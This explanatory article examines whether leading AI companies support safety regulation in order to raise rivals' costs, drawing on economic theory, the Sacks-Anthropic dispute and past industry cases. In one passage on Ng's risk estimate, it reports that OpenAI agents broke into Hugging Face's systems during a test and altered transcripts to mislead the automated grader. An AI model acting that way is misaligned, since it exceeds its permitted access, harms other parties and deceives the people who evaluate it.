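# Do leading AI companies back safety regulation to raise their rivals' costs?

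## What does the charge against AI companies that ask for regulation say?

Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked governments to regulate their industry. They cite safety, saying that more powerful systems could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that humans could lose control of them. Critics suspect the companies of seeking an advantage over smaller rivals. Safety rules cost money, and a large firm can bear the cost more easily than a small one, so it may benefit from rules that appear to be against its interest. Since 2023, investors, rival researchers and a White House adviser have accused the leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, the economists' term for regulation that comes to serve the firms under it rather than the public.

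### The accusation and the reply

The best-known version of the charge comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" in 2025. On 14 October of that year he wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it mainly responsible for a rush of state legislation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Pietsch (2025) reported the post the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The Decoder, in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, traced the quarrel to Senate Bill 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed about two weeks earlier with Anthropic's support.

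By August 2026 Sacks had left that post, and the argument had moved from state law to a national testing body for AI models. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes remarks from the same month in which he described the plan as a repackaged "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, and predicted that it would "become pure regulatory capture".

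In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked AI companies and the US government to slow the technology's development together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him. Sacks told them both to go ahead. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced at length, he wrote that their companies already had a duopoly on the most advanced models, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He objected to the conditions: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", a regulatory approval process, and outside evaluators whose independence he doubted. If the companies would not slow down without these, he wrote, the public would know that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or else electioneering. He preferred to leave the industry to product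 liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its product does. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) centres on this preference.

Sacks was repeating a three-year-old argument. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made it in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), using the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase for a coalition in which one party makes money from a rule and the other supports it on principle. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who would earn more if regulation produced "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" to the bootleggers. A month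 later he said on a podcast that the big companies wanted protection from open-source software as well as from start-ups, as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made the same point to the US Senate late in 2023. He wrote in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that large firms that would rather not compete with open-source software were stoking fear to obtain licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. When Ng said something similar in the press, Elon Musk disagreed, saying the risk came from supercomputer clusters worth billions of dollars, not from garage start-ups (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI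 industry" in a post that Tangermann quoted in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun later repeated the accusation against Anthropic alone, after the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight and a senator called for tougher rules (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

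The accusers have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, he sat on Meta's board when he wrote his essay, and Meta was then giving away the models that LeCun wanted regulators to leave alone. If a financial stake is enough to discredit the companies' case for regulation, it also discredits much of the case against regulation.

Anthropic has answered the charge more fully than the other companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups buy Anthropic's products, so damaging them would make no sense. But the start-ups that build on Claude are mostly different firms from those that might train a competitor to it,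 which weakens this second argument. In August 2026 he went further, writing on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that whether a rule entrenches large firms depends on what is in it.

### What the rules would cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. Training sets a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. Computers process enormous quantities of text and other data, compare the model's predictions with what actually follows, and adjust the parameters a little each time. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

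Rough arithmetic shows why few companies can do this. Nvidia's H100, the kind of chip developers used for such work in 2023, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them working perfectly would need about twelve days for 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months for 10^26, and real runs fall well short of perfect efficiency. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, put the price at about $40,000 a chip, so ten thousand cost about $400 million, not counting buildings, electricity or engineers. The developer spends this money before it has any customers, and spends the same amount however popular the model becomes.

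Both sides accept that this expense limits competition even without regulation. Crombie and Nicastro write that capital costs make entry difficult and that regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible. Amodei says that the need for computing power tends to concentrate AI in a few hands. The two sides disagree about how much harder regulation would make it to compete.

Some competitors avoid part of the expense by using open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. Many people in this dispute call these models "open source", though strictly that term also implies access to the training code and data. A small firm can sell services based on an open-weight model that it could never have afforded to train, competing with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access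 to models on their own servers. Open-weight models also pose a problem for regulators, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The critics often speak of "regulation" as though it were one thing, but the proposals differ a great deal in what they would demand.

The lightest rules require developers to publish information. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their safety protocols for frontier models, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared such transparency to labels on food and medicine.

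In third-party evaluation, an outside body tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules.

Licensing means that nobody may train or release a covered model without prior government approval. Altman asked for this in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license large-scale models and set tests for them to pass. The Econlib article treats that request as a plain attempt to keep other firms out.

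The newest proposals would limit the pace of development across the whole frontier. Amodei's September essay called for regulating all US frontier companies, arguing that this would bind even those unwilling to cooperate. It also called for rules that keep capabilities in balance with safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes the passage and replies that such rules would strangle new companies, though its writer concedes that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions.

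The boundaries between these kinds of rule can shift. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The proposal would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. A compulsory test amounts to a licence if the government can stop the release of a model that fails. That is why Sacks compares testing bodies to the FDA, while their supporters compare them to lighter arrangements.

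### Four claims inside one accusation

"Regulatory capture" packs several statements together, and some of them can be true while others are false:

1. The rules burden rivals more than incumbents, the firms already established at the frontier.
2. The incumbents gain on balance, after paying their own costs.
3. The incumbents support the rules because they expect to gain.
4. The rules are therefore bad.

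In his reply to Sacks, Kahn compares AI regulation to restaurant regulation. Suppose a city requires a yearly hygiene inspection that costs each restaurant $2,000. A café with sales of $200,000 pays 1 per cent of its revenue, while a chain with a hundred branches and sales of $200 million pays 0.1 per cent. The chain may still support the rule without wanting to hurt the cafés, because one bad outbreak of food poisoning keeps customers away from every restaurant in town. Even if the chain's owner cared nothing for hygiene and wanted the cafés to close, as critics allege of AI companies, the inspections would prevent the same illnesses, and the city would still have to weigh those illnesses against the cafés it might lose. Kahn thinks the trade-off is a good one, and notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Frontier AI has only a handful of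 leading firms, so a rule that removed two or three challengers would matter much more.

Few of the critics make all four claims with equal force. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, considers many safety advocates undoubtedly sincere but argues that regulatory capture can still follow, because sincere campaigners give political cover to firms that benefit. Dave Karpf distrusts the companies but wants regulation. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that Amodei should not be deciding how to police a race his own company is winning. Even Andreessen wrote that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

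Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect regulation to burden rivals, which is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require, and start-ups do not. In a September 2026 Townhall column, most of which he says Claude wrote, Erick Erickson adds that an audit is a fixed cost that a big company absorbs easily, whereas liability grows with what a product does. This argument is sound if small firms have to undergo the audit, but the exemptions that Amodei cites are meant to prevent that. The size of the burden therefore depends on what compliance costs, which developers the thresholds cover, and how the rules treat open-weight models, which later sections discuss separately.

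It is harder to say whether incumbents would gain, partly because the critics describe two different markets. The R Street Institute sees intense competition: five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Firms under that much pressure could profit from having fewer challengers. Sacks describes a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and cites the two companies' own claim that their lead is widening. If he is right, the rivals that a licence would keep out pose little threat, and the two companies would gain little by excluding them. They would gain more from an agreement to spend less on racing each other, which is closer to an ordinary cartel.

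Sacks argued that if the companies were sincere, they would slow down without waiting for Washington. But a company that feared both the technology and that its competitors would not stop would ask for a rule that binds everyone, and so would a company that wanted protection from competitors. Because the request would be the same, evidence of motive has to come mainly from which bills the companies have supported or opposed and what those bills would have cost them.

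The last claim, that the rules are bad, depends on how dangerous the technology is, and here Ng is more explicit than most critics. To illustrate the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century, he gave the Senate a hypothetical calculation. He multiplied a 0.1 per cent chance that a leading system goes rogue by a 1 per cent chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and by a 1 per cent chance that it acquires the means, which gives one in ten million. If the risk were that low, preventing extinction would justify almost no burden on start-ups. Ng justified the 0.1 per cent by saying that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, trying to complete a test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and altered transcripts of their activities to mislead the automated grader.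 One break-in is far from extinction and does not provide a better estimate, but it weakens his reason for choosing 0.1 per cent.

Ng also supported some regulation. He told the senators that organisations with a large reach should face stricter transparency requirements than small ones, since they can do more harm and can better afford to comply. Legislators followed similar reasoning when they put a revenue threshold into SB 53, the law Sacks and Anthropic quarrelled over in 2025.

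## When does a firm gain from a rule that raises its own costs?

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. For a long time, economists had mostly treated regulation as a government remedy for market failure. Stigler reasoned that firms would try to use the state's power to compel people, which no private firm lawfully has, to their own advantage.

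Stigler named four things an industry might ask for: cash, limits on the entry of new rivals, measures affecting substitutes and complements (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread), and help in fixing prices. Critics of AI companies mostly have limits on entry in mind, and Stigler explained why an industry might prefer such limits to money. If the government paid every oil refiner a subsidy, new refineries would open to collect it and each owner's share would shrink. He put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, and thought the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that refiners would have had to share it with newcomers. His general hypothesis was that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had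 not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler argues that voters put up with this because few have any reason to study the matter. A quota costs each household a little and earns each refiner a great deal, so refiners pay for a campaign and households stay out of it.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s the American states set weight limits for trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found tighter limits where rail hauls were short and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler also tried to predict when each state began licensing barbers, veterinarians and other occupations from each occupation's size and concentration in cities, but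 more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

Stigler also saw that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, and larger refiners were allowed a smaller percentage. Lawmakers may therefore exempt small AI developers whatever the large ones want. So an exemption is weak evidence of the large firms' intentions unless they asked for it, as Anthropic says it did with SB 53.

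### How far lawmakers will go

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, was dissatisfied with the idea that a single group captures all the benefits. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, supposed that a regulator wants the largest possible majority, M, and wrote it as

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from a rule, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the probability that anyone else opposes the regulator. A bigger benefit raises f, but it also raises h because other people have to pay for it.

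Suppose an industry has no production costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its profit peaks at $2,500, when the price is $50. Cutting the price to $49 lowers that profit by $1 and saves buyers about $50. A regulator who could win any votes from the buyers would make that cut, and would keep cutting until taking another dollar from the industry lost him as much support as it gained. Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and an industry gets less from a regulator than it would from a perfectly run cartel.

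Two of Peltzman's other results seem to weaken the case made by critics of the AI companies. He thought politicians had less to gain from regulating an oligopoly, a market with a few competing sellers, because its price already lies between the competitive and the monopoly level. He also expected regulation to shift from protecting producers to protecting consumers in industries that are growing and improving their technology. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. However, his model is about regulated prices, and AI safety rules do not set prices, so the results apply only loosely. In the critics' favor, Stigler had conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into campaigning for legislation.

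### Coal miners' wages

Stigler's airlines kept newcomers out with a legal barrier that cost them little. The AI companies are asking for rules that would raise their own costs too. Economists found an early example of this in the coalfields. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965, large coal companies were accused of agreeing with the miners' union on wages and welfare payments that small companies could not afford, even though the large companies would have to pay the same wages.

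Oliver Williamson analysed the case in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968). In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman summarised his point that the industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for the small mines, which relied on labour, than for the large ones, which relied on machinery.

Suppose a mechanised mine needs a quarter of an hour of labour for each ton of coal and a small mine needs a full hour. The union wins a rise of $4 an hour. The mechanised mine's cost goes up by $1 a ton and the small mine's by $4. If the small mines were only just covering their costs, and buyers still need some of their coal, the price has to rise by $4. The mechanised mine then makes $3 more on every ton because it agreed to pay higher wages.

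Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned this into a general theory. They compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave and then raises its prices. The large firm loses money first, faster than its smaller rivals do, and may never recover the loss. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they stay, because firms with higher costs cut their output straight away. It does not need large financial reserves, and the rule may be hard to reverse. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

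### The profit condition

The theory starts with one dominant firm and a "competitive fringe" of firms too small to influence the price. Each fringe firm produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986; journal version 1987) gives the fuller mathematical treatment.

Let α stand for the strictness of a rule and q for the number of units the dominant firm sells. The price it can charge, P, depends on q, since it has to accept a lower price to sell more. P also depends on α, since a stricter rule changes how much the fringe supplies. The firm's total cost, C, depends on q and α too. Its profit is

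π = P(q, α)·q − C(q, α)

Now tighten the rule slightly and hold q where it was. Write P_α for the rise in the price per unit of strictness and C_α for the rise in the firm's total cost. Revenue goes up by P_α·q and cost by C_α, so the firm gains if P_α·q is greater than C_α. Dividing both sides by q gives

P_α > C_α / q

A firm gains from a rule that raises its own costs if, at its existing output, the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

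The firm may then want to change its output. If it already gains at its old output, the change can only add to the gain, which is why Salop and Scheffman call the condition sufficient. For a tiny change in the rule, the condition is also necessary, because a tiny change in output from the profit-maximising level has almost no effect on profit. After a large change in the rule, a firm could fail to meet the condition at its old output and still gain by expanding to take sales its rivals had given up.

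The price rises because the rule makes the fringe's output dearer to produce, so the fringe supplies less. It need not rise by the whole of the fringe's extra cost, since some buyers will go without. In the 1983 paper the relation, rearranged, is

rise in price = rise in fringe's marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)·ε_s))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, and ε_s is the percentage by which the fringe's supply rises in response to the same increase.

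Suppose ε is 1, ε_s is 4 and the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market. A rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by about $6.15, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If it has 90 per cent of the market and nothing else changes, the price rises by only $2.86, because the fringe's costs affect the price less when the fringe supplies less of the market.

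A dominant firm is more likely to profit from a rule when the rule burdens smaller competitors heavily and the dominant firm lightly, and when buyers have few alternatives. If buyers can switch to a supplier the rule doesn't cover, the price cannot rise much. An American rule that sent customers to a foreign developer would hurt the leading American companies along with their American rivals.

A safety rule can also raise the price by making people more willing to buy, though Salop and Scheffman mostly assumed that the rule leaves demand unchanged. The price then goes up for every seller, as it might for the restaurants in Kahn's comparison once customers trust the kitchens. Such a rule can satisfy the condition without harming any competitor, so showing that a company would profit from a rule does not show that the profit would come from excluding rivals.

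Even when demand stays the same, a rule can benefit every firm in the industry, including the rivals, as an agreement to restrict output would. This can happen if the rule adds more to the cost of the last units produced than to the average cost of all units, and buyers are not very sensitive to price. Salop and Scheffman describe such cases as closer to collusion than to predation. They also found that overall economic welfare falls if the price rises and the dominant firm does not expand, but can rise if output moves from high-cost producers to a low-cost one.

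### When everyone pays the same fixed cost

The condition suits costs that grow with output, such as wages. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature concentrated on these. Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is fixed, such as the cost of the audit in Erickson's column. A fixed cost does not change the cost of producing one more unit, so it gives a firm that stays in the market no reason to raise its price. A fixed cost can raise the price only by reducing the number of firms.

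The following example has several large firms instead of one, which is closer to frontier AI. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is total output, so each further unit sold lowers the price by 1. A unit costs c to produce, and a − c = 120, so the highest-paying buyer will pay 120 more than that cost. Each of n identical firms also pays a fixed cost of 300, which can represent the cost of training a model. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given.

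A firm selling q units earns (120 − Q)·q before its fixed cost. Its profit is highest when 120 − Q − q = 0. Because the firms are identical, Q = n·q, so each sells 120/(n + 1) units. The price exceeds c by the same amount, so each firm's profit is (120/(n + 1))² minus its fixed cost.

With five firms, each sells 20 units and earns 400, which leaves 100 after its fixed cost of 300. A sixth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to about 294, which wouldn't cover the fixed cost, so it stays out. A new rule then adds the same fixed amount to every firm's costs.

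| Compliance cost | Firms that survive | Profit of each survivor | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 150 | 4 | 126 | 24 |
| 200 | 4 | 76 | 24 |
| 300 | 3 | 300 | 30 |

A cost of 50 cuts every firm's profit from 100 to 50 and drives nobody out. At 150, five firms would each lose 50, so one leaves, and the remaining four sell more at a higher price and earn 126 each. Those four gain from any cost between 100 and 176, but at 200 they are worse off than they were without the rule. Above 276 another firm leaves, and the remaining three gain from any cost up to 500. An incumbent that wanted to profit from such a rule would have to know its rivals' finances well, because a cost slightly too low or too high would leave it worse off.

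A firm would also have to know that it would survive. Identical firms cannot tell which of them will leave. At a cost of 150, each has a four-in-five chance of earning 126 and a one-in-five chance of earning nothing. That averages 100.8, compared with a certain 100 without the rule, and a gain of 0.8 would not justify spending much on lobbying. The strategy makes sense for a firm with some advantage, such as an existing legal department or more money to cover losses while it waits for others to leave.

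A firm that expects the rule to drive it out of the market will oppose it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats lobbying as an auction in which a rule passes only if the producers that benefit gain more in total than the other producers lose. At a cost of 150, the four surviving firms gain 26 each, or 104 in total, and the firm that leaves loses 100, so the survivors win narrowly. At 160, the survivors gain only 64 in total and would be outbid. Buyers lose 392 at either level because they pay a higher price and buy less, but the paper assumes that consumers are too scattered to take part in the auction. Any harm that the rule prevented would have to be weighed against the buyers' loss.

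Exempting smaller rivals changes the result. Suppose the 150 applies only to companies with large total revenues, and the rule covers just one of the five firms because it owns other businesses. The other four pay nothing, all five stay, and the price does not move. The covered firm goes from a profit of 100 to a loss of 50. If that continued, it would leave the market, and an exempt newcomer could take its place. A company trying to exclude its rivals would not ask for an exemption that included them, though it might willingly exempt firms that were never going to compete with it.

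The rule can also benefit existing firms by keeping new ones out. Suppose the market grows, so that the keenest buyer will now pay 130 more than a unit costs. If a sixth firm entered, all six would earn about 45 each. If every firm also had to pay a compliance cost of 50, the sixth would lose about 5 by entering, so it would stay out, and the original five would earn about 119 each. The same cost hurt every firm in the smaller market, but here it benefits all five because it keeps out a rival that would otherwise enter.

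Salop and colleagues explain why incumbents might prefer to keep out entrants, calling this a "better buy" than constraining an established competitor. An established firm has already spent money it cannot recover, so it will stay as long as sales cover its continuing expenses, and it will pay to defeat a rule that threatens it. A firm that has not yet entered has less to lose. The argument fits AI training well, since a developer cannot recover the money it spent training a model by withdrawing it. But the next generation of models needs new spending, and a rule may drive out an established developer when it has to decide whether to pay again.

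A rule that raises unit costs can increase a firm's profit without driving any rival out of the market, provided it raises rivals' costs more. In the earlier market of 120, if the rule adds 4 to one firm's unit cost and 6 to each of its four rivals', all five stay in business. The favoured firm's profit rises from 100 to about 127, while each rival's falls to about 48. If the rule instead added 5 to every firm's unit cost, each would earn about 67.

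### Bootleggers and Baptists

These models show why a firm might want a costly rule, but not how it could win public support for one. Bruce Yandle explained that. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always object to costly rules, and occasionally feared that he and his colleagues would get the rules abolished.

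Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this with the coalition that Andreessen later invoked. In his example, bootleggers and Baptists both support laws that close bars on Sundays, though they need not conspire or even like each other. Yandle thought the most successful campaigns of this sort tie a transfer of money to a widely felt public concern.

The bootlegger comparison fits AI companies imperfectly. A bootlegger does not obey the law he supports, so his own costs do not rise and, in Salop and Scheffman's terms, he gains from any increase in the price he can charge. A frontier developer that asks for mandatory testing has to undergo the testing itself. It is more like a large bar that supports an expensive Sunday licence because it believes smaller bars cannot afford one, and whether it gains depends on the arithmetic above.

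Yandle also concluded that regulators have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. He wrote that such rules have "a false ring of fairness". A single requirement for every developer would resemble the flat compliance cost in the worked example, and could hurt small firms even if nobody designed it to.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". A later working paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), tested the theory against the paper author's experience in several administrations and found the pattern everywhere, although the moral arguments that prevailed varied with the government in office. The pattern does little to separate good rules from bad ones, because almost any rule that passes will have some firm that stands to gain and sincere supporters who may be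 right.

### Rivals within one industry

A rule that raises rivals' costs sets one part of an industry against another, though Stigler usually wrote of "the industry" as if its members wanted the same thing. Oster's *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups* (1982) examines these divisions, and Salop and colleagues credit her with important earlier work on the connection between the politics of regulation and raising rivals' costs. They split an industry into two groups, A and B, and asked what each would pay to obtain or stop a rule. AI has more divisions than that. Developers of open-weight models, companies that sell access to models on their own servers, and start-ups that build on other firms' models would each face different costs from the same statute, so we learn little from hearing that "the AI industry" supports or opposes a bill.

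The usual accusation of "regulatory capture" can mislead here, because the phrase often suggests that an existing agency has come under the influence of the firms it oversees. Those firms would normally want lenient treatment, so the evidence would be weak enforcement or favours to established companies. When Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, no such agency existed. His critics were accusing him of wanting a new rule that would keep others out.

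A rule can raise rivals' costs even when honest officials enforce it strictly. Strict enforcement works better for the incumbent, because lax enforcement would let rivals escape the expense. An incumbent's campaign for generous waivers for itself therefore suggests ordinary capture. An incumbent that campaigns for strict enforcement against everyone may be trying to exclude competitors, or it may be worried about safety.

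A company can pursue both aims. It could help create an agency and then influence its decisions as the best-informed party the agency deals with. Salop and Scheffman allow for this overlap. In one reading of their model, the dominant firm is trying to capture an agency that is choosing between two regulations.

Salop and colleagues proposed their model as a way to test the suspicion that firms support a rule for profit. If the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and increase its supporters' profits, one can discard that suspicion, though this would not prove that the rule corrects a market failure. They also thought that a regulation could raise both consumers' welfare and producers' earnings, so a profitable rule is not necessarily a bad one. They wrote in 1984 that only empirical testing could settle how much each explanation accounted for, and that economists had done very little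 of it.

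## What happened when large firms backed regulation in other industries?

Large firms in other industries have asked for regulation, and some rules have reduced the number of their smaller competitors. Researchers have found it much harder to show that the firms that asked for regulation were the ones that gained from it.

### Meat, cigarettes and toys

In the 1880s several European governments banned American pork, saying that it carried disease. In the United States, local butchers told customers that the beef the big Chicago packers shipped across the country in refrigerated rail cars was unsafe. A federal inspection stamp addressed both complaints, and the large packers welcomed the Meat Inspection Act of 1891. Congress passed a much stricter law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with the Chicago slaughterhouses. By then the packers were fighting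 mainly over who would pay. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted to charge them a fee for each animal, but under the final law the Treasury paid for inspection.

The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), treated the episode as a case of big business getting the regulation it wanted. But the packers probably gained more from customers' trust than from higher costs for rivals. The federal law did not cover small firms that sold within a single state, so it could hardly have driven them out. This resembles the case that Salop and Scheffman mostly set aside, in which a rule makes people more willing to buy. Johnson, Mittelhammer and Blayney (1994), in *Stock price reaction to regulation in the meat packing industry*, found that a single piece of news about later regulation could shift the wealth of the industry's owners by as much as 4 per cent, and that the effect depended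 on the type of rule.

The tobacco case looks more like exclusion. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half the cigarettes in the United States when it backed a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The bill became law in 2009 and restricted advertising, which a little-known brand needs more than a famous one. It also required manufacturers to get FDA permission for a new product, unless the product was substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007. Reynolds and Lorillard challenged the marketing restrictions in court, and Philip Morris did not join them.

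Public-health groups supported the same law because they wanted fewer people to smoke, so its supporters are a good example of Yandle's coalition. The law did cost Philip Morris money, since the FDA funds its tobacco work with fees that rise with each company's market share. Nobody can observe the American cigarette market without the law, so we cannot work out from the company's later profits what the law was worth to it.

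In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because contractors in China had used lead paint. The toy industry's trade association then asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory. The recalls helped bring about the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required makers of children's products to send samples to an approved laboratory. The next year, regulators approved several of Mattel's own laboratories, on condition that the company shielded them from its influence, so Mattel was among the companies best prepared to comply. People who made wooden toys in small batches had to buy tests from outside laboratories, which could cost more than the profit on a batch. After they protested, Congress told the regulators in 2011 to find cheaper arrangements for them.

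People remember these cases because a large firm took an unexpected side, so the cases can't show how often large firms support rules that leave them worse off. They also show who wanted a law more clearly than who profited from it. To find out who profited, economists have looked at share prices, factory closures and company accounts.

### Share prices and cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in the air of textile mills. The industry challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981.

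Economists used event studies to test how the rule affected profits. An event study estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole stock market, and treats any difference around important news as investors' judgement of that news. If the dust rule would hurt small mills enough to raise the price of cloth, shares in the mills that could comply cheaply should have risen.

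Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, found that textile firms' shares rose around the time OSHA's cotton dust rule came into effect in 1980. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, they measured the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months around that date and found unusually high returns for both cotton firms and makers of artificial fibres. Other economists cited the result as a case where regulation had been profitable for firms.

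Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied daily share returns around seventeen events in the making of the rule. No single event had a statistically significant effect on share prices. Together, the returns suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and saw no advantage for the larger cotton firms. Their best estimate was that the rule cut the market value of cotton firms by about 23 per cent.

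The later study has the better design. The earlier study's monthly returns over a year also reflect all the other news that reached its fourteen companies in that time, while the later study's daily returns around seventeen dates leave less room for coincidence. Its estimate of 23 per cent is still imprecise, with a range from an insignificant loss to the full cost that OSHA had originally predicted. But the study gives no support to the idea that large cotton firms gained.

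Share prices can also hold steady when a rule is expensive. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* examined 35 electricity companies that owned the power plants the law would cover first, and found that their shares did not noticeably fall when President George H. W. Bush announced his proposals in June 1989. Investors may have expected compliance to be cheap, or expected the companies to pass the cost on to customers.

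The mills' attitude changed after they had complied. When OSHA (1985) amended the rule, it kept the dust limits for yarn-making and weaving, noting that the industry had met them with modern, more productive equipment and at a lower cost than predicted. The manufacturers' trade association and the textile workers' union agreed that the limits should stay. By then most mills had already bought the machinery, so repeal would not have refunded their money and might have helped competitors that had not yet bought any. An industry that has fought a rule for years can therefore have a commercial reason to keep it, though it may also simply have found that the rule worked. Viscusi's *Cotton dust regulation* concluded that the rule improved workers' health far more cheaply than expected, although the cost was still well above his estimates of what the improvement was worth.

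Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 to compare the assets, equity and costs of textile and clothing firms with their revenue. The surviving firms looked more efficient after 1981, and the smaller ones bore more of the cost disadvantage. But the number of firms fell throughout the period while imports rose, so the dust rule was only one of several pressures on them. The study adjusted for imports but had no unregulated mills for comparison.

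### Small factories under pollution rules

Share prices provide little information about firms that were never listed, which include most small ones. The Chicago economist Peter Pashigian counted factories instead. He gave a general account of the work in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* in 1983 and published the technical version in 1984.

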